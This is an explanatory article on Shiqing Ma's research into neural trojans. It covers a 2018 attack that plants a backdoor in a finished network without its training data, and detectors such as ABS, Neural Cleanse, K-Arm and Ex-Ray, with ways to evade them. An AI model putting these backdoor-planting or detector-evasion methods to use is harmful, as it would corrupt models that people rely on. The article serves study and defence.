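# Shiqing Ma's research on neural trojans: attacks, detection and data ownership

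## To 2018: from computer forensics to planting a trojan in a finished network

A neural trojan, also called a backdoor, is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a neural network. It stays dormant until a chosen signal, called the trigger, appears in the input. The network then produces the output the attacker wants, called the target label. For example, a face-recognition network with a trojan identifies people correctly in ordinary photographs, but identifies any face carrying a certain coloured stamp as one particular person. Researchers measure a trojan by its attack success rate, the share of inputs carrying the trigger that produce the target label. The attacker also has to keep the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs high, because users are likely to check it.

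Shiqing Ma, a computer security researcher at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, has co-written papers introducing several such attacks and many of the methods for finding and removing trojans. He wrote many of these papers with the group of Xiangyu Zhang, his doctoral adviser at Purdue University.

The risk comes from using networks that someone else trained. Training a large network can take weeks on many processors, so people hire a cloud provider to do it or download a finished model. Pang, Zhang and colleagues, in *TROJANZOO* (2020), cite an estimate that more than 13.7% of the deep-learning projects on the code-sharing site GitHub reused at least one pre-trained network in 2016. The user receives matrices of numbers, called weights, and nobody can find a malicious instruction by reading them, as an analyst sometimes can with program code. Published models often also lacked a checksum,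 a short fingerprint that shows whether someone has altered a file. Gu, Liu and colleagues, in the 2019 version of *BadNets*, found that 20 of 27 model pages in the Caffe Model Zoo, a public collection of models, listed none. One popular model had a checksum that did not match its file, and none of the 25 comments on its page mentioned the mismatch.

### From intrusion tracing to neural networks

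Ma received his bachelor's degree from Shanghai Jiao Tong University in 2013 and his doctorate from Purdue in 2019. He was an assistant professor at Rutgers University from September 2019 to June 2023, then moved to UMass Amherst, where he is now an associate professor. He became known for his work on provenance tracing, which means recording how programs, files and network connections affect one another so that an investigator can trace a break-in back to its source. A busy computer produces far more events than anyone can store or read. *ProTracer* (2016), by Ma, Zhang and Xu, therefore followed dependencies between events as they happened and wrote to the log only when it found a useful one. ProTracer won a Distinguished Paper Award at NDSS, a computer security conference, and a related system called MPI won another at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2017. In 2023 the National Science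 Foundation gave Ma its CAREER award for younger faculty, a grant of $530,737 over five years. This grant also funds forensics research. Rutgers University's notice *Shiqing Ma* describes a project on reconstructing attacks against large systems that contain AI components, and does not mention trojans.

The link between the two lines of work is clearest in his thesis, *Effective and Efficient Computation System Provenance Tracking*. There Ma describes deep-learning systems as hard to interpret and vulnerable to attack, and proposes treating their internal variables as a kind of provenance. His UMass Amherst profile page, *Shiqing Ma*, says he aims to build systems that combine machine learning with program analysis, so that users can check both the system and its algorithms for security. He has said little in public about policy or about AI risk more broadly. *SOURCE CODE* (Ma, 2023), a set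 of slides for the US intelligence research agency IARPA, has a heading "AI Safety", but under it he lists topics that his papers treat as security problems: data poisoning, adversarial examples and the protection of intellectual property in generative AI.

### An attack without the training data

In August 2017, *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) described an attacker who controls the training. The attacker stamps the trigger on a share of the training images, gives them false labels and trains the network on the mixture. In their longer 2019 version, Gu and colleagues found that poisoning 10% of the training set was enough for the attack to work on a network that reads handwritten digits. A traffic-sign detector classified more than 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs when they had a yellow square the size of a Post-it note on them, and it lost less than one point of average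 accuracy on clean images.

*Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (2018), by Liu, Ma and colleagues, assumes an attacker with less access. This attacker has the finished model, including its structure and every weight, but has no training or test data and played no part in the original training. Anyone who downloads a public model, alters it and uploads the result is in this position. The assumption is realistic because people who publish models often withhold the data for privacy or copyright reasons. The paper does not cite BadNets. It mentions A. Geigel's trojan work from 2013 and 2014 and distinguishes its own attack from Geigel's, which also needed control of the training phase.

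Liu and colleagues first tried a simple attack. They collected photographs of other people, stamped them with the trigger, labelled them all as the target person and trained the downloaded network a little further. They used incremental learning, which adds new material to a model while disturbing its existing abilities as little as possible. The trigger worked on 99% of stamped faces from outside the original training set, but on only 36% of stamped images from the original set. The network already tied those faces firmly to their own names, and small changes to the weights could not override that. To make larger changes without ruining the model's normal behaviour, the attacker needed a replacement for the missing training data. A trigger that had a strong effect inside the network before retraining would also help.

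The attack supplies both, in three steps, and begins with the trigger. A neuron in a network is a small unit that computes one number, its activation, from the outputs of the layer before it. The attacker fixes the trigger's shape and position, say an Apple logo in one part of the picture, and leaves its colours open. The attacker then picks a neuron in an inner layer by adding up the absolute values of the weights that lead into each one and taking the neuron with the largest total. Poorly connected neurons barely respond to anything drawn in the trigger area, so they make bad targets. A search then looks for the colours that excite the chosen neuron, by minimising this cost:

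cost(x) = (v₁ − f₁(x))² + (v₂ − f₂(x))² + …

Here x is the input image, f₁(x) is the activation of the first chosen neuron on that image, and v₁ is the high value the attacker wants it to reach. With a single neuron there is only one term. The cost is the squared distance between the neurons' current activations and the attacker's target values. In each round the program calculates how the cost would change with each pixel, ignores every pixel outside the logo, and shifts the rest slightly in the direction that lowers the cost. It stops when the cost falls below a threshold or the rounds run out. In the paper's illustration the target activation is 100. The plain logo produces 0.1 and the finished trigger produces 10, which is well below the target but enough for the attack.

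The program then generates substitute training images, one set for each label the network can output. For the face model, it starts from an average of many faces in an unrelated public collection and adjusts the pixels until the network assigns the label with high confidence. It also smooths out sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, because the network could otherwise learn this noise as a feature. The resulting images usually look nothing like the person the label stands for, but they work fairly well in training as substitutes for that person's photographs.

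In the last step, the attacker retrains the network on two versions of each reconstructed image, one unmodified with its own label and one stamped with the trigger and given the target label. The retraining changes only the layers after the chosen neuron. It strengthens the path from that neuron to the target label and weakens other connections to that label, so that the network does not start misclassifying ordinary faces as the target.

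### What the experiments found

The main test case was VGG-FACE, a public face-recognition network with 38 layers and about 15 million neurons. In their demonstration, Liu and colleagues chose the actor A. J. Buckley as the target. After the attack, the network identified stamped photographs of Jennifer Lopez, Ridley Scott and Abigail Breslin as Buckley with high confidence. Of the three, it had learned only Breslin's face, which it still recognised without the stamp. Across the whole test, accuracy on the original data fell by 2.6 points to 75.4%, while the trigger worked on 95.5% of the original images and all of the images from outside that data.

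The same method worked on networks for speech, age and the sentiment of sentences:

| Network | Accuracy after the attack | Fall, in points | Success on original data | Success on outside data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | 75.4% | 2.6 | 95.5% | 100% |
| Speech recognition | 96% | 3 | 100% | 100% |
| Age recognition | 55.6% | 0.2 | 100% | 100% |
| Sentence sentiment | 75.5% | 3.5 | 90.8% | 88.6% |

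The trigger was a short burst of noise for speech and a sequence of five words in a 64-word input for sentences. For faces, the original-data column is more informative, because almost any version of the attack can redirect a stranger's face, which the network does not classify confidently.

The attack also succeeds more often on original images when the trigger is optimised to excite an inner neuron rather than the output neuron for the target. With the trigger's size and transparency held fixed, the inner neuron gave 100% success on these images and the output neuron 18.7%, with accuracy on clean images at 78.0% in both cases. Liu and colleagues explain that the existing connection between a small patch and the final output is weak, and that aiming at the last layer leaves no later layers to retrain. The choice of inner neuron matters too. A randomly chosen one stayed at zero however long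 the search ran, and the resulting attack reached 47.4%, while the best-connected neuron in the same layer went from 0 to 107 and gave 91.6%.

The attack succeeded more often when the trigger was more visible. The success rate on original faces was 71.5% when the trigger covered 4% of the picture, 98.8% at 7%, and 100% at 10%. Making the trigger more transparent lowered the success rate on original images, from 86.8% at 30% transparency to 36.2% at 70%. That last figure seems inconsistent with the headline result of 95.5%, for which the paper also lists a transparency of 70%. Perhaps 70% opacity was meant there. In either case, a person could see the face trigger.

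For driving, they used a model that steers a car in the Udacity simulator, and made a roadside billboard the trigger. They retrained the model to turn slightly right whenever the billboard was in view. Steering error on the normal road stayed at 0.018 after the attack, but rose to 0.393 with the billboard in sight. The model makes each decision from the position where the last one left the car, so slight turns can add up, and in the test run the car went off the track. They tested the attack only in this game-like simulator, not on a real car.

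Liu and colleagues also tested whether a trojan survives transfer learning, in which a user adapts a model to a new task, usually by keeping most of the network and retraining its last layers. They retrained the last two layers of their trojaned age model to recognise gender. The target label, an age range, no longer existed, so the trigger could not force a chosen answer, but it still lowered accuracy. The adapted model scored 76.2% on normal faces and 56.0% on faces stamped with the trigger, which is not far above guessing between two answers. A clean model adapted in the same way scored 76.7% and 74.8%. Gu and colleagues later wrote that the Purdue attack covered only outsourced training, which overlooks this test, though their own study of transfer from American to Swedish traffic signs went further.

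Liu and colleagues showed that an attacker who adds a public benchmark's own data to the retraining can make the trojaned model score higher on that benchmark than the original. For VGG16, a well-known image classifier, the gain was 2.7 points and the trigger still worked 99% of the time. They attribute the gain to overfitting and say it does not make the model better, but someone choosing between downloads by benchmark score would pick the trojaned one. They did not upload the trojaned model, for security and ethical reasons.

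They also tried a defence that other researchers had built against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that an untampered model gets them wrong. The defence simplifies each picture before the network processes it, in the hope of destroying the alteration. Reducing the colours to one bit per channel cut accuracy on clean faces from 71.75% to 30.4% and raised the trigger's success from 83.65% to 96.65%. Blurring reduced the trigger's success to 52.1% at the strongest setting, but accuracy on clean faces also fell by about nine points. That drop slightly overstates the harm blurring would normally do, because they had retrained the model to do worse on blurred clean images to make the defence less practical.

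By their own timings, Liu and colleagues took more than three days to trojan the face model, though they write that the attack can trojan a very complex model "within a single day". Generating the substitute images took 5,000 minutes, about three and a half days, with another 218 minutes for retraining and 13 for the trigger. The slides of their conference talk are more accurate, giving the time for this network, with its 2,622 labels, as several days. The other four networks took between about two and seven hours. All of this ran on an ordinary laptop without a graphics processor, so the attack is still worrying even at the slower speed.

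### A first defence, and the attack's later use

Liu and colleagues proposed a simple defence at the end of the paper. A trojaned model is biased towards one label, so a user can collect the model's mistakes and count how often it wrongly gives each label. The clean face model's mistakes were spread almost evenly over the labels, but in the trojaned model the target label stood out. They report similar patterns in their other trojaned models and conclude only that the approach could "potentially detect such attacks". They give no detection rate and do not specify whether the inputs behind the count included images stamped with the trigger. This matters because a user who suspects a trojan has labelled test data at best and no examples of the trigger. They also did not test the defence against an attacker who knows about it and deliberately spreads the errors across labels.

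The attack became a standard test case. Pang and colleagues included it, under the name TrojanNN, in TrojanZoo, an open platform for comparing 12 attacks and 15 defences. They class its trigger as partly optimised, since the attacker fixes the shape and position and the search fills in the pattern. They list nothing designed to help it survive later retraining or evade a known defence. They also found that training a trojaned model from scratch seems to work better than retraining a clean one, so an attacker who has only the finished model probably gets a less effective attack. The platform's defences include ABS, a scanner that Liu, Ma and others published in 2019. It looks for inner neurons that push a model towards one label.

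## 2018 and 2019: searching for faults and trojans inside a network

ABS was one of several methods that Ma, Zhang and their colleagues based on software debugging. A programmer debugging a program looks at the values of its variables partway through and compares a run that fails with one that works. A neural network's intermediate values, called activations, may also show where a fault lies. The abstract of a National Science Foundation grant that helped pay for ABS, reproduced in the gr, database Grantome, describes neural networks as "essentially programs", with activations as their variables and layers as their phases. The analogy is limited because a network has no faulty line to correct. One mistake usually involves many neurons, so the network has to be repaired through more training.

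*MODE* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2018) looks inside a network for the causes of ordinary errors, such as a digit reader that keeps mistaking other digits for a 1. Ma and colleagues cut the network off at an inner layer, freeze everything up to that point and train a new output layer on top. The weight between a neuron and a label then measures how much the neuron matters for that label. They measure this for images correctly read as 1 and for images wrongly read as 1, and the difference identifies the neurons behind the mistakes. MODE then favours new training images of 1 that lack the misleading features, and adds three random images for each one it selects. On 15 models for digits and clothing, this raised average accuracy on the faulty label from 75% to 93% in about seven minutes. Adding computer-generated images without selection reached 85% at best and took 11 times as long. These models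 had plenty of room to improve, since Ma and colleagues had trained them on only 30% of the data. On six finished models without obvious faults, overall accuracy rose by one to six points. *HUDD* (2022), a paper on a later debugging tool, compares the two methods on the same images but with different network designs. MODE raised accuracy from 83% to 89%, and HUDD raised it from 84% to 97%.

### AmI and Carlini's test

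Tao, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability*, used inner neurons to detect adversarial examples. They worked on VGG-FACE, the network used in the 2018 trojaning attack. In their example, the network identifies a photograph of the actress Isla Fisher as A. J. Buckley after changes too small for a person to notice. Her eyes, nose and mouth look the same, so the network must be relying on something else. Their detector, AmI, therefore checks whether the network's answer depends on features a person would recognise.

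AmI first has to find the neurons that respond to each feature. For the nose, it puts other people's noses on a face and lists the neurons that change more than most in their layer. It then puts the original nose on other faces and lists the neurons that hardly change. The neurons on both lists become the "witnesses" for that nose. AmI repeats this on ten images and takes a majority vote. It then makes a second copy of the network, in which it weakens the other neurons and multiplies each witness neuron's activation by

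2.15 − e^(−x/β)

Here x is how far the activation lies above the minimum, in standard deviations, and β controls how quickly the factor climbs from 1.15 towards 2.15. If the two copies classify the image as different people, AmI flags it. Tao and colleagues reported that AmI detected 94% of adversarial examples from seven kinds of attack and wrongly flagged 9.91% of ordinary images. Feature squeezing, another detection method that simplifies each image, detected 55% and wrongly flagged 23.3%.

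Nicholas Carlini, then at Google Brain, published a rebuttal within months. The entire abstract of *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* (Carlini, 2019) is the word "No." He picked a wrong label at random and, ignoring AmI, made an image that the original network assigned to that label with high confidence. He then checked whether AmI's altered copy of the network gave the same wrong answer, and tried again if it did not. He always succeeded, after a median of 25 attempts, so AmI's detection rate on the final images was 0%, lower than its false alarm rate.

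The retries explain how 94% and 0% can both be right. If an attack usually took dozens of attempts to succeed, AmI must have rejected most of the images. But the detector's code was public, so an attacker could test images in private and use only one that passed. Tao and colleagues had measured how often AmI catches a fixed batch of attacks, not whether it stops someone who keeps trying.

Their paper also set no limit on how far an attacker could alter an image. They told Carlini privately that they had meant a maximum change of 0.01 per pixel, about a third of what almost all earlier work allowed. His attack succeeded within that limit.

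Ma, Ye and Mehnaz (2023), who were not part of the original team, partly defended AmI in *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings*. (This is Qian Ma of Pennsylvania State University, not Shiqing Ma.) They objected that Carlini had counted only the images that got through and had left β at its default of 60. When they set β to 5, AmI caught all four examples that had fooled it in their reproduction of his attack. But at the default setting it caught only 19% and 40% of two kinds of patch attack, where Tao and colleagues had reported 97% and 98%. Ma, Ye and Mehnaz could match the published figures only by choosing β separately for each attack, with values from 8 to 19, and a defender does not know in advance which attack to expect.

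The low setting also has a serious drawback. In a table in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (Ma and Ye, 2025), AmI with β at 5 caught all 1,320 altered images that fooled the face network, but it also flagged 4,948 of the 5,385 (92%) that did not. A detector that flags nearly everything will catch Carlini's images too. Ma and Ye also found that AmI's results changed with the operating system and the software library.

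Security researchers usually test a defence with an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of that defence. Carlini broke AmI without one, though he expected that an adaptive attack would succeed in far fewer attempts. He advised finding out why an attack fails before crediting the defence. The problem has persisted. *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (Carlini, 2024) describes how he broke another published defence by changing one line of its evaluation code.

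Ma, Liu and colleagues (2019) did test their own detector, *NIC*, against an adaptive attack. NIC borrows the idea of an invariant, a condition that holds whenever a program runs correctly. It trains only on ordinary inputs, learning what activations normally look like within each layer and how one layer's features normally lead to the next layer's. It then flags inputs that break these patterns. For example, an early layer's features may suggest a bat and the next layer's a bird, since both have wings, but a jump from dog to bird is suspicious. NIC caught over 90% of the malicious inputs from each of 11 attacks, including images with trojan triggers. False alarms were below 4% in most cases and below 15% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. On handwritten digits, an attacker who knew everything about NIC needed 1.4 times as much distortion and 1,200 times as long. NIC made the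 attack much harder but did not rule it out. The NIC team reported these figures itself, whereas an outsider's test revealed AmI's failure.

### Neural Cleanse and its weak points

NIC checks inputs as they arrive. Someone who has just downloaded a model would rather know beforehand whether it contains a trojan. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, approached this by treating a trojan as a shortcut. It normally takes large changes to make a network classify every picture as an airplane. If the network has a trojan for that label, a patch the size of the trigger is enough. In their notation, slightly simplified:

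δ(all → t) ≤ |T| ≪ δ(all → i), for every clean label i

Here δ(all → t) is the smallest change that turns every input into the target label t, and |T| is the size of the trigger. Neural Cleanse looks for this change by trigger inversion, which uses optimisation to search for an input change that acts as a trigger. It runs the search once for each label and raises an alarm if the change for one label is much smaller than the others. Wang and colleagues also tried the simple defence from the 2018 attack paper, counting a model's mistakes by label, but it consistently failed on one of their trojaned models, a traffic-sign reader.

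*ABS* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019) reported several weaknesses in Neural Cleanse. Its search can return a real feature of the target class instead of the trigger. On one network with a yellow rectangle as the trigger for "airplane", it found something close to the rectangle 60% of the time and something like a wing the other 40%, depending on its random starting point. Neural Cleanse also needs many images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, it detected about 67% of trojans with all 50,000 training images but only 20% with one image per class. In a test of trigger sizes, it found every trigger covering up to 4% of the picture, 40% of those covering 6%, and none of the larger ones. An attacker has little reason to keep the trigger small, since nobody sees it before the attack. Neural Cleanse also struggles with feature-space triggers, which are transformations, such as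 photo filters, that change different pixels in each image.

### How ABS works

Liu and colleagues looked for the trojan in the network's inner neurons. Training on images stamped with the trigger teaches the network that the trigger is a very strong sign of the target label, and they expected one or a few neurons to carry this association. They call these neurons compromised. When a compromised neuron's activation falls in a certain range, it pushes the network to the target label regardless of the input. Their method, ABS (Artificial Brain Stimulation), is named after the practice of stimulating parts of a brain with electric current and watching the response.

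ABS runs the network on a clean image and records the activations. It then varies the activation of one neuron, holds the rest of its layer fixed, and records the output for each label. In a common type of network, a neuron in the next layer computes

f(x) = max(0, w·x + c)

where x is the activation under test, w is the weight connecting the two neurons, and c is the fixed contribution of everything else. If w is positive, the graph is flat up to x = −c/w and then rises in a straight line. Later layers combine such lines and can add more bends, so each label's output is a chain of straight segments. An exact calculation could find every bend, but it took hours on a complex network. ABS instead tries a range of values for x and adds more wherever three neighbouring results do not lie roughly on a line. It also uses slightly different values of x for each label, because a narrow peak missed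 on one curve may show up as a bend on another.

ABS next picks out suspicious neurons. For each neuron and label, it measures how far the neuron can raise the label's output above its normal level, and keeps the smallest rise across all the images. A trojan should work on every image, while an ordinary feature may strongly affect only some. ABS then ranks the neurons by how much more they raise their most affected label than the next one, because an ordinary feature often supports several labels.

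ABS then checks the ten highest-ranked neurons by trigger inversion. For each one, it searches for a small patch that strongly activates that neuron while leaving the rest of the layer unchanged. Usually no such patch exists for an ordinary neuron, because the same part of the picture affects many neurons. For triggers that are photo filters, ABS instead searches for a transformation that combines each pixel with the maximum, minimum and average of the pixels around it.

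Liu and colleagues illustrate the method with a tiny network that distinguishes airplanes from cars. On a normal airplane picture, one inner neuron has an activation of 20 and its neighbour has 0. Varying the first neuron's activation produces a sharp peak in the "car" output at around 70, while varying the neighbour's produces none. The search then finds a patch that raises the first neuron's activation from 20 to 70. This raises the car output from 0.1 to 1.2, and the network classifies the airplane as a car. The patch also makes the network classify other pictures as cars, so ABS flags the network as trojaned.

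### What the tests found

The main test covered 177 trojaned and 144 clean models, at a time when most work on trojan defences used fewer than ten. Liu and colleagues trained 170 of the trojaned models, using nine triggers, including coloured patches, faint patterns and two Instagram filters. The other seven came from earlier papers. ABS was given one image per label. It scores each model by the share of images that its best recovered trigger sends to a single label.

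Trojaned models scored between 77% and 100%, and most scored 100%. The lowest score came from a traffic-sign detector whose trigger was a picture of a bomb, but the clean version scored only 5%, so the two were still easy to tell apart. The margin was narrower on CIFAR-10, where some clean models scored 80% and some trojaned ones 90%. The CIFAR-10 test used only ten images, one per label, so a ten-point difference may reflect a single image.

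Some clean models scored 80% because they had learned to associate antlers with deer so strongly that an antler-like pattern made them classify most other pictures as deer. Most deer pictures in CIFAR-10, the training data, show antlers. Later papers call such a weakness, which no attacker planted, a natural backdoor. It makes scanning harder because the pattern has the same effect as a trigger. Liu and colleagues suggest checking whether a recovered trigger also appears in ordinary pictures of the target label, but they had not built such a check.

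The comparison with Neural Cleanse favoured ABS by a wide margin:

| Images and trigger | ABS, one image per label | Neural Cleanse, one image per label | Neural Cleanse, full training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, patch or faint pattern | 98–100% | 7–27% | 60–73% |
| CIFAR-10, photo filter | 97–98% | 17% | 17–33% |
| Traffic signs, patch or faint pattern | 98–100% | 0–33% | 60–100% |
| Traffic signs, photo filter | 99–100% | 17% | 22–33% |

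The Neural Cleanse figures are shares of trojaned models detected, while the ABS figures are averages of the score described above. Neural Cleanse's 0% and 100% on traffic signs both come from a single downloaded model. The triggers covered about 6% of the picture, the size at which Neural Cleanse starts to fail. ABS probably still has an advantage, especially with few images or with photo filters, but its advantage on small patches is likely smaller than the table shows.

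ABS was also faster, particularly on networks with many labels, because Neural Cleanse has to search each label in turn. ABS scanned the face network, which has thousands of labels, in about five hours, while Neural Cleanse had not finished after 96 hours.

Liu and colleagues then scanned 30 models from the Caffe Model Zoo, 15 that estimated age and 15 that classified gender, without knowing whether any held a trojan. ABS found a pattern that made one age model put 88.1% of 1,000 test images in the 25–32 group, while no other age model scored above 57%. They call this model "fairly suspicious, or at least faulty". It could have a trojan or a natural weakness like the antlers, and the scan cannot distinguish between the two. One gender model reached 85.9%, but that is less surprising because several others scored close to it and there were only two labels.

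### Assumptions and further tests

ABS relies on Liu and colleagues' stated assumptions that each target label has one trigger, which works on almost any image, and that changing a single neuron is enough to expose the trojan. An attacker could break the single-neuron assumption by spreading the trojan over several neurons that have an effect only together. ABS could test groups of neurons, but the number of combinations grows very quickly. ABS also needs more images and raises more false alarms when a trigger works only on pictures of one class.

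Liu and colleagues tested ABS against three adaptive attacks of their own on CIFAR-10 models. One made the activations within a layer as similar as possible, so that no neuron would stand out. The other two limited the average and the maximum change that the trigger made to the activations. They strengthened each attack until the model lost more than three points of accuracy or further strengthening would have made little difference. ABS still detected all of these models, but it had to examine the top 40 neurons instead of the top ten. They left more sophisticated attacks to future work.

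In independent tests on TrojanZoo, the platform that includes ABS, Pang and colleagues found that scanners of this type often recover a trigger that overlaps with the planted one but is not identical to it. Most of the defences on the platform failed against adaptive attacks. Combining different kinds, such as a model scanner and an input filter, made them considerably more robust. These findings describe the defences as a group and do not include a failure rate for ABS.

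In the notes to the published ABS code, Liu qualifies the one-image result, writing that more images can make ABS more stable. The code includes a set of 50 images for CIFAR-10 as well as the original ten. For the first four rounds of TrojAI, a US government contest in detecting trojans, the team also changed the inversion step so that the search raised the target label's output directly, as well as stimulating the suspicious neuron.

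## 2020 to 2024: subtler triggers and the US government's detection contest

TrojAI was a US government programme that tested whether researchers could find trojans in models they had not built. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, announced it in 2019 and started it in 2020. In 2022 IARPA extended the work from detecting trojans to removing them. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, lists Ma among the contributing researchers and devotes a section to the methods of the "Purdue-UMass performers".

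For each round, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) prepared a large set of models, about half of them trojaned, and released some of them, labeled as trojaned or clean. Each team submitted its detector as a sealed program, which NIST ran offline on hidden models, and NIST posted the scores on a public leaderboard. Nobody could inspect the test models by hand, and in the early rounds a detector had about ten minutes per model.

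Each detector had to estimate the probability that a model contained a trojan. NIST scored these estimates by ROC-AUC, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1.0 if every trojaned model ranks above every clean one. It also used cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes. Answering 50% every time gives a cross-entropy of 0.693, and a team had to get below half of that to pass a round.

The early rounds used image classifiers trained on invented traffic signs pasted onto street scenes. The triggers were coloured polygons and Instagram filters. Some trojans worked on images of any class, while others worked only on images of one class, called the victim class.

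### Too many labels to search

Neural Cleanse searches for a trigger for each label in turn. To find a trojan that affects only one victim class, it must also search every pair of victim and target classes, so a model with 23 labels needs 529 searches in all. Shen, Liu and colleagues report that Neural Cleanse could not finish scanning one such model in 15 hours (*Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization*, 2021).

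The existing shortcuts were unreliable. One stopped after ten steps and continued only with the labels that had the smallest triggers so far, but on a model with 14 labels this discarded the real target. ABS depends on picking the right neurons, but on one trojaned model it ranked the compromised neuron 134th and searched only the top ten. Shen and colleagues put ABS's average accuracy over the first four rounds at 69%, much weaker than its near-perfect separation of models in 2019.

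Their own scanner, K-Arm, borrows from the multi-armed bandit, the problem of a gambler who must find the best-paying slot machine without wasting too much money on the others. Each label or pair of labels is one machine. K-Arm gives each of them two short rounds of trigger inversion and then works on one at a time. It usually picks the one with the highest score, but 30% of the time it picks at random, so that a slow starter still gets a chance. The score is

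(first trigger size − current trigger size) / time spent + β / current trigger size

where β is a constant that sets the weight of the second term. (The paper prints the subtraction the other way round, which would reward a lack of progress, so this is presumably a slip.) Early in the search the score mostly reflects how fast the trigger is shrinking, and later how small it has become. A clean label's trigger may shrink quickly at first but then gets stuck, while the real target's keeps shrinking. K-Arm reports a trojan if the smallest trigger ends up below a fixed size.

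Shen and colleagues added two refinements. The first quickly screens out labels that rarely score highly on clean images. A trojaned network has learned to associate the victims' ordinary features with the target label, so it raises that label's score even without the trigger. On ImageNet models, this screening cut the candidate labels from 1,000 to 20. The second refinement is a symmetry check. A small patch can turn either of two similar classes into the other, whereas a planted trigger usually works in only one direction.

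On contest models with polygon triggers, averaged over rounds two to four, the results were:

| Scanner | Accuracy | Seconds per model |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 57% | about 32,000 |
| K-Arm, basic version | 79% | 1,773 |
| K-Arm with screening | 78% | 138 |
| K-Arm with screening and symmetry check | 89% | 278 |

Most of the speed thus comes from the bandit and the screening, while the symmetry check adds 11 points of accuracy but doubles the scanning time. Reese and colleagues report that K-Arm took 62% to 99% less time to scan models than ABS and Neural Cleanse. K-Arm came first in two of the first four rounds and second in the other two. However, in about 10% of a sample of trojaned models, the real target never stood out. An attacker who knows about the screening can also train the model to hide the raised score. On ten small models, this cut K-Arm's detection rate from 100%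 to 40%, but it also lowered the attacked model's accuracy from 80.0% to 65.5%, which a buyer would probably notice.

Neural Cleanse describes a trigger by a pattern of colours and a mask that sets how strongly each pixel takes on the pattern. Its search has to adjust both at once, and often gets stuck because it multiplies them. Tao, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning*, replaced the pattern and mask with two variables for each pixel, one for making it brighter and one for making it darker. Their method was 2.15 times as fast as Neural Cleanse and found much smaller triggers. On one ImageNet model with no planted trojan, Neural Cleanse changed about 27,000 pixels to make the model classify 28% of sea turtle images as kangaroos. The new method changed 822 pixels and succeeded on 70%.

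### Clean models that look trojaned

A small trigger is therefore weak evidence of an attack. The deer antlers that confused ABS were a natural backdoor, and *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) found natural backdoors in up to 40% of the 552 clean models in TrojAI's second round. Some of the invented signs differed only in a small central symbol, so a patch resembling that symbol could make a model mistake one sign for another. Natural backdoors also occur in models trained on real photographs. A patch of 25 by 25 pixels resembling a junco's eyes and beak made a clean ImageNet model classify 78% of hummingbirds as juncos.

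The planted polygons ranged from 85 to 3,200 pixels, so a search limited to very small triggers could miss the larger ones. When ABS searched for triggers of up to 3,200 pixels, it raised more than 400 false alarms on the 552 clean models.

Liu and colleagues responded with symmetric feature differencing, which they built into a tool called Ex-Ray. It takes a trigger that another scanner has found and checks whether the trigger consists of features that normally distinguish the two classes. Reese and colleagues explain the idea with two people, Alex and Brian, whose faces differ only in the nose. If someone puts Brian's nose on a picture of Alex, the network should identify Brian, and the reverse swap should make it identify Alex. Swapping the mouths as well would work but is unnecessary, so only the nose counts as a difference.

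A nose falls on different pixels in different photographs, so Ex-Ray makes the swap inside the network. At one inner layer, it searches for the smallest set of neurons whose activations, when exchanged between the two images, also exchange the answers:

h(M·g(v) + (1 − M)·g(t)) = V

h((1 − M)·g(v) + M·g(t)) = T

Here v is an image of the victim class V (Alex) and t is one of the target class T (Brian). The function g is the network up to the chosen layer, and h is the rest. M has one entry for each neuron. An entry of 1 swaps the neuron's activation, 0 leaves it alone, and a value in between mixes the two activations. Ex-Ray looks for the M whose entries have the smallest sum while satisfying both equations across a set of image pairs. For Alex and Brian, M should pick out the neurons that respond to the nose.

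Ex-Ray then repeats the search, comparing pictures of Alex with the same pictures carrying the recovered trigger, to find the neurons through which the trigger works. If these largely overlap with the nose neurons, the trigger is only a substitute for Brian's nose, and Ex-Ray dismisses the alarm. If they are mostly other neurons, Ex-Ray reports a trojan. The swap has to work in both directions because a trigger can also succeed by hiding Alex's nose without supplying Brian's, and a one-way comparison would miss the connection.

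Liu and colleagues tested Ex-Ray on the triggers that ABS had found in the public contest models:

| Round and trigger | Trojaned models found, ABS alone | With Ex-Ray | False alarms, ABS alone | With Ex-Ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, polygon | 254 of 276 | 198 | 218 of 552 | 19 |
| 2, filter | 260 of 276 | 204 | 293 of 552 | 32 |
| 3, polygon | 235 of 252 | 200 | 208 of 504 | 46 |
| 3, filter | 213 of 252 | 149 | 334 of 504 | 39 |
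| 4, polygon | 137 of 143 | 105 | 355 of 504 | 53 |
| 4, filter | 331 of 361 | 242 | 376 of 504 | 46 |

Overall accuracy rose by 17 to 41 percentage points. It also rose by 25 points when Neural Cleanse supplied the triggers, and by 2 to 15 with a scanner from the research institute SRI International. But Ex-Ray also caused more trojans to be missed. For polygon triggers in round two, the number missed rose from 22 to 78, and for filter triggers in round three, Ex-Ray missed 103 of 252. Accuracy counts missed trojans and false alarms equally, but someone protecting a critical system may prefer to investigate ABS's longer list of suspect models.

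On the hidden test models, ABS alone had ROC-AUC scores of 0.74, 0.82 and 0.55 in rounds two to four. Adding Ex-Ray and some tuning raised the scores to about 0.90 in all three. ABS did worst in round four because NIST supplied only two to five clean images per label, and a search can easily find a meaningless pattern that works on so few images.

Ex-Ray can also catch trojans with large triggers, because it judges a trigger by its features, not its size. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing*, tested it on triggers such as reflections in glass and mixtures of two objects. It classified 80% to 88% of models correctly, compared with 50% to 70% for Neural Cleanse, ABS and K-Arm. The supplement to *Complex Backdoor Detection* (2022) reports 82.5% accuracy on WaNet, an attack that slightly warps the picture, and 87.5% on an attack whose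 trigger changes with each input. Liu and colleagues also point out that an attacker could try to evade Ex-Ray by building the trigger from the target class's own natural features.

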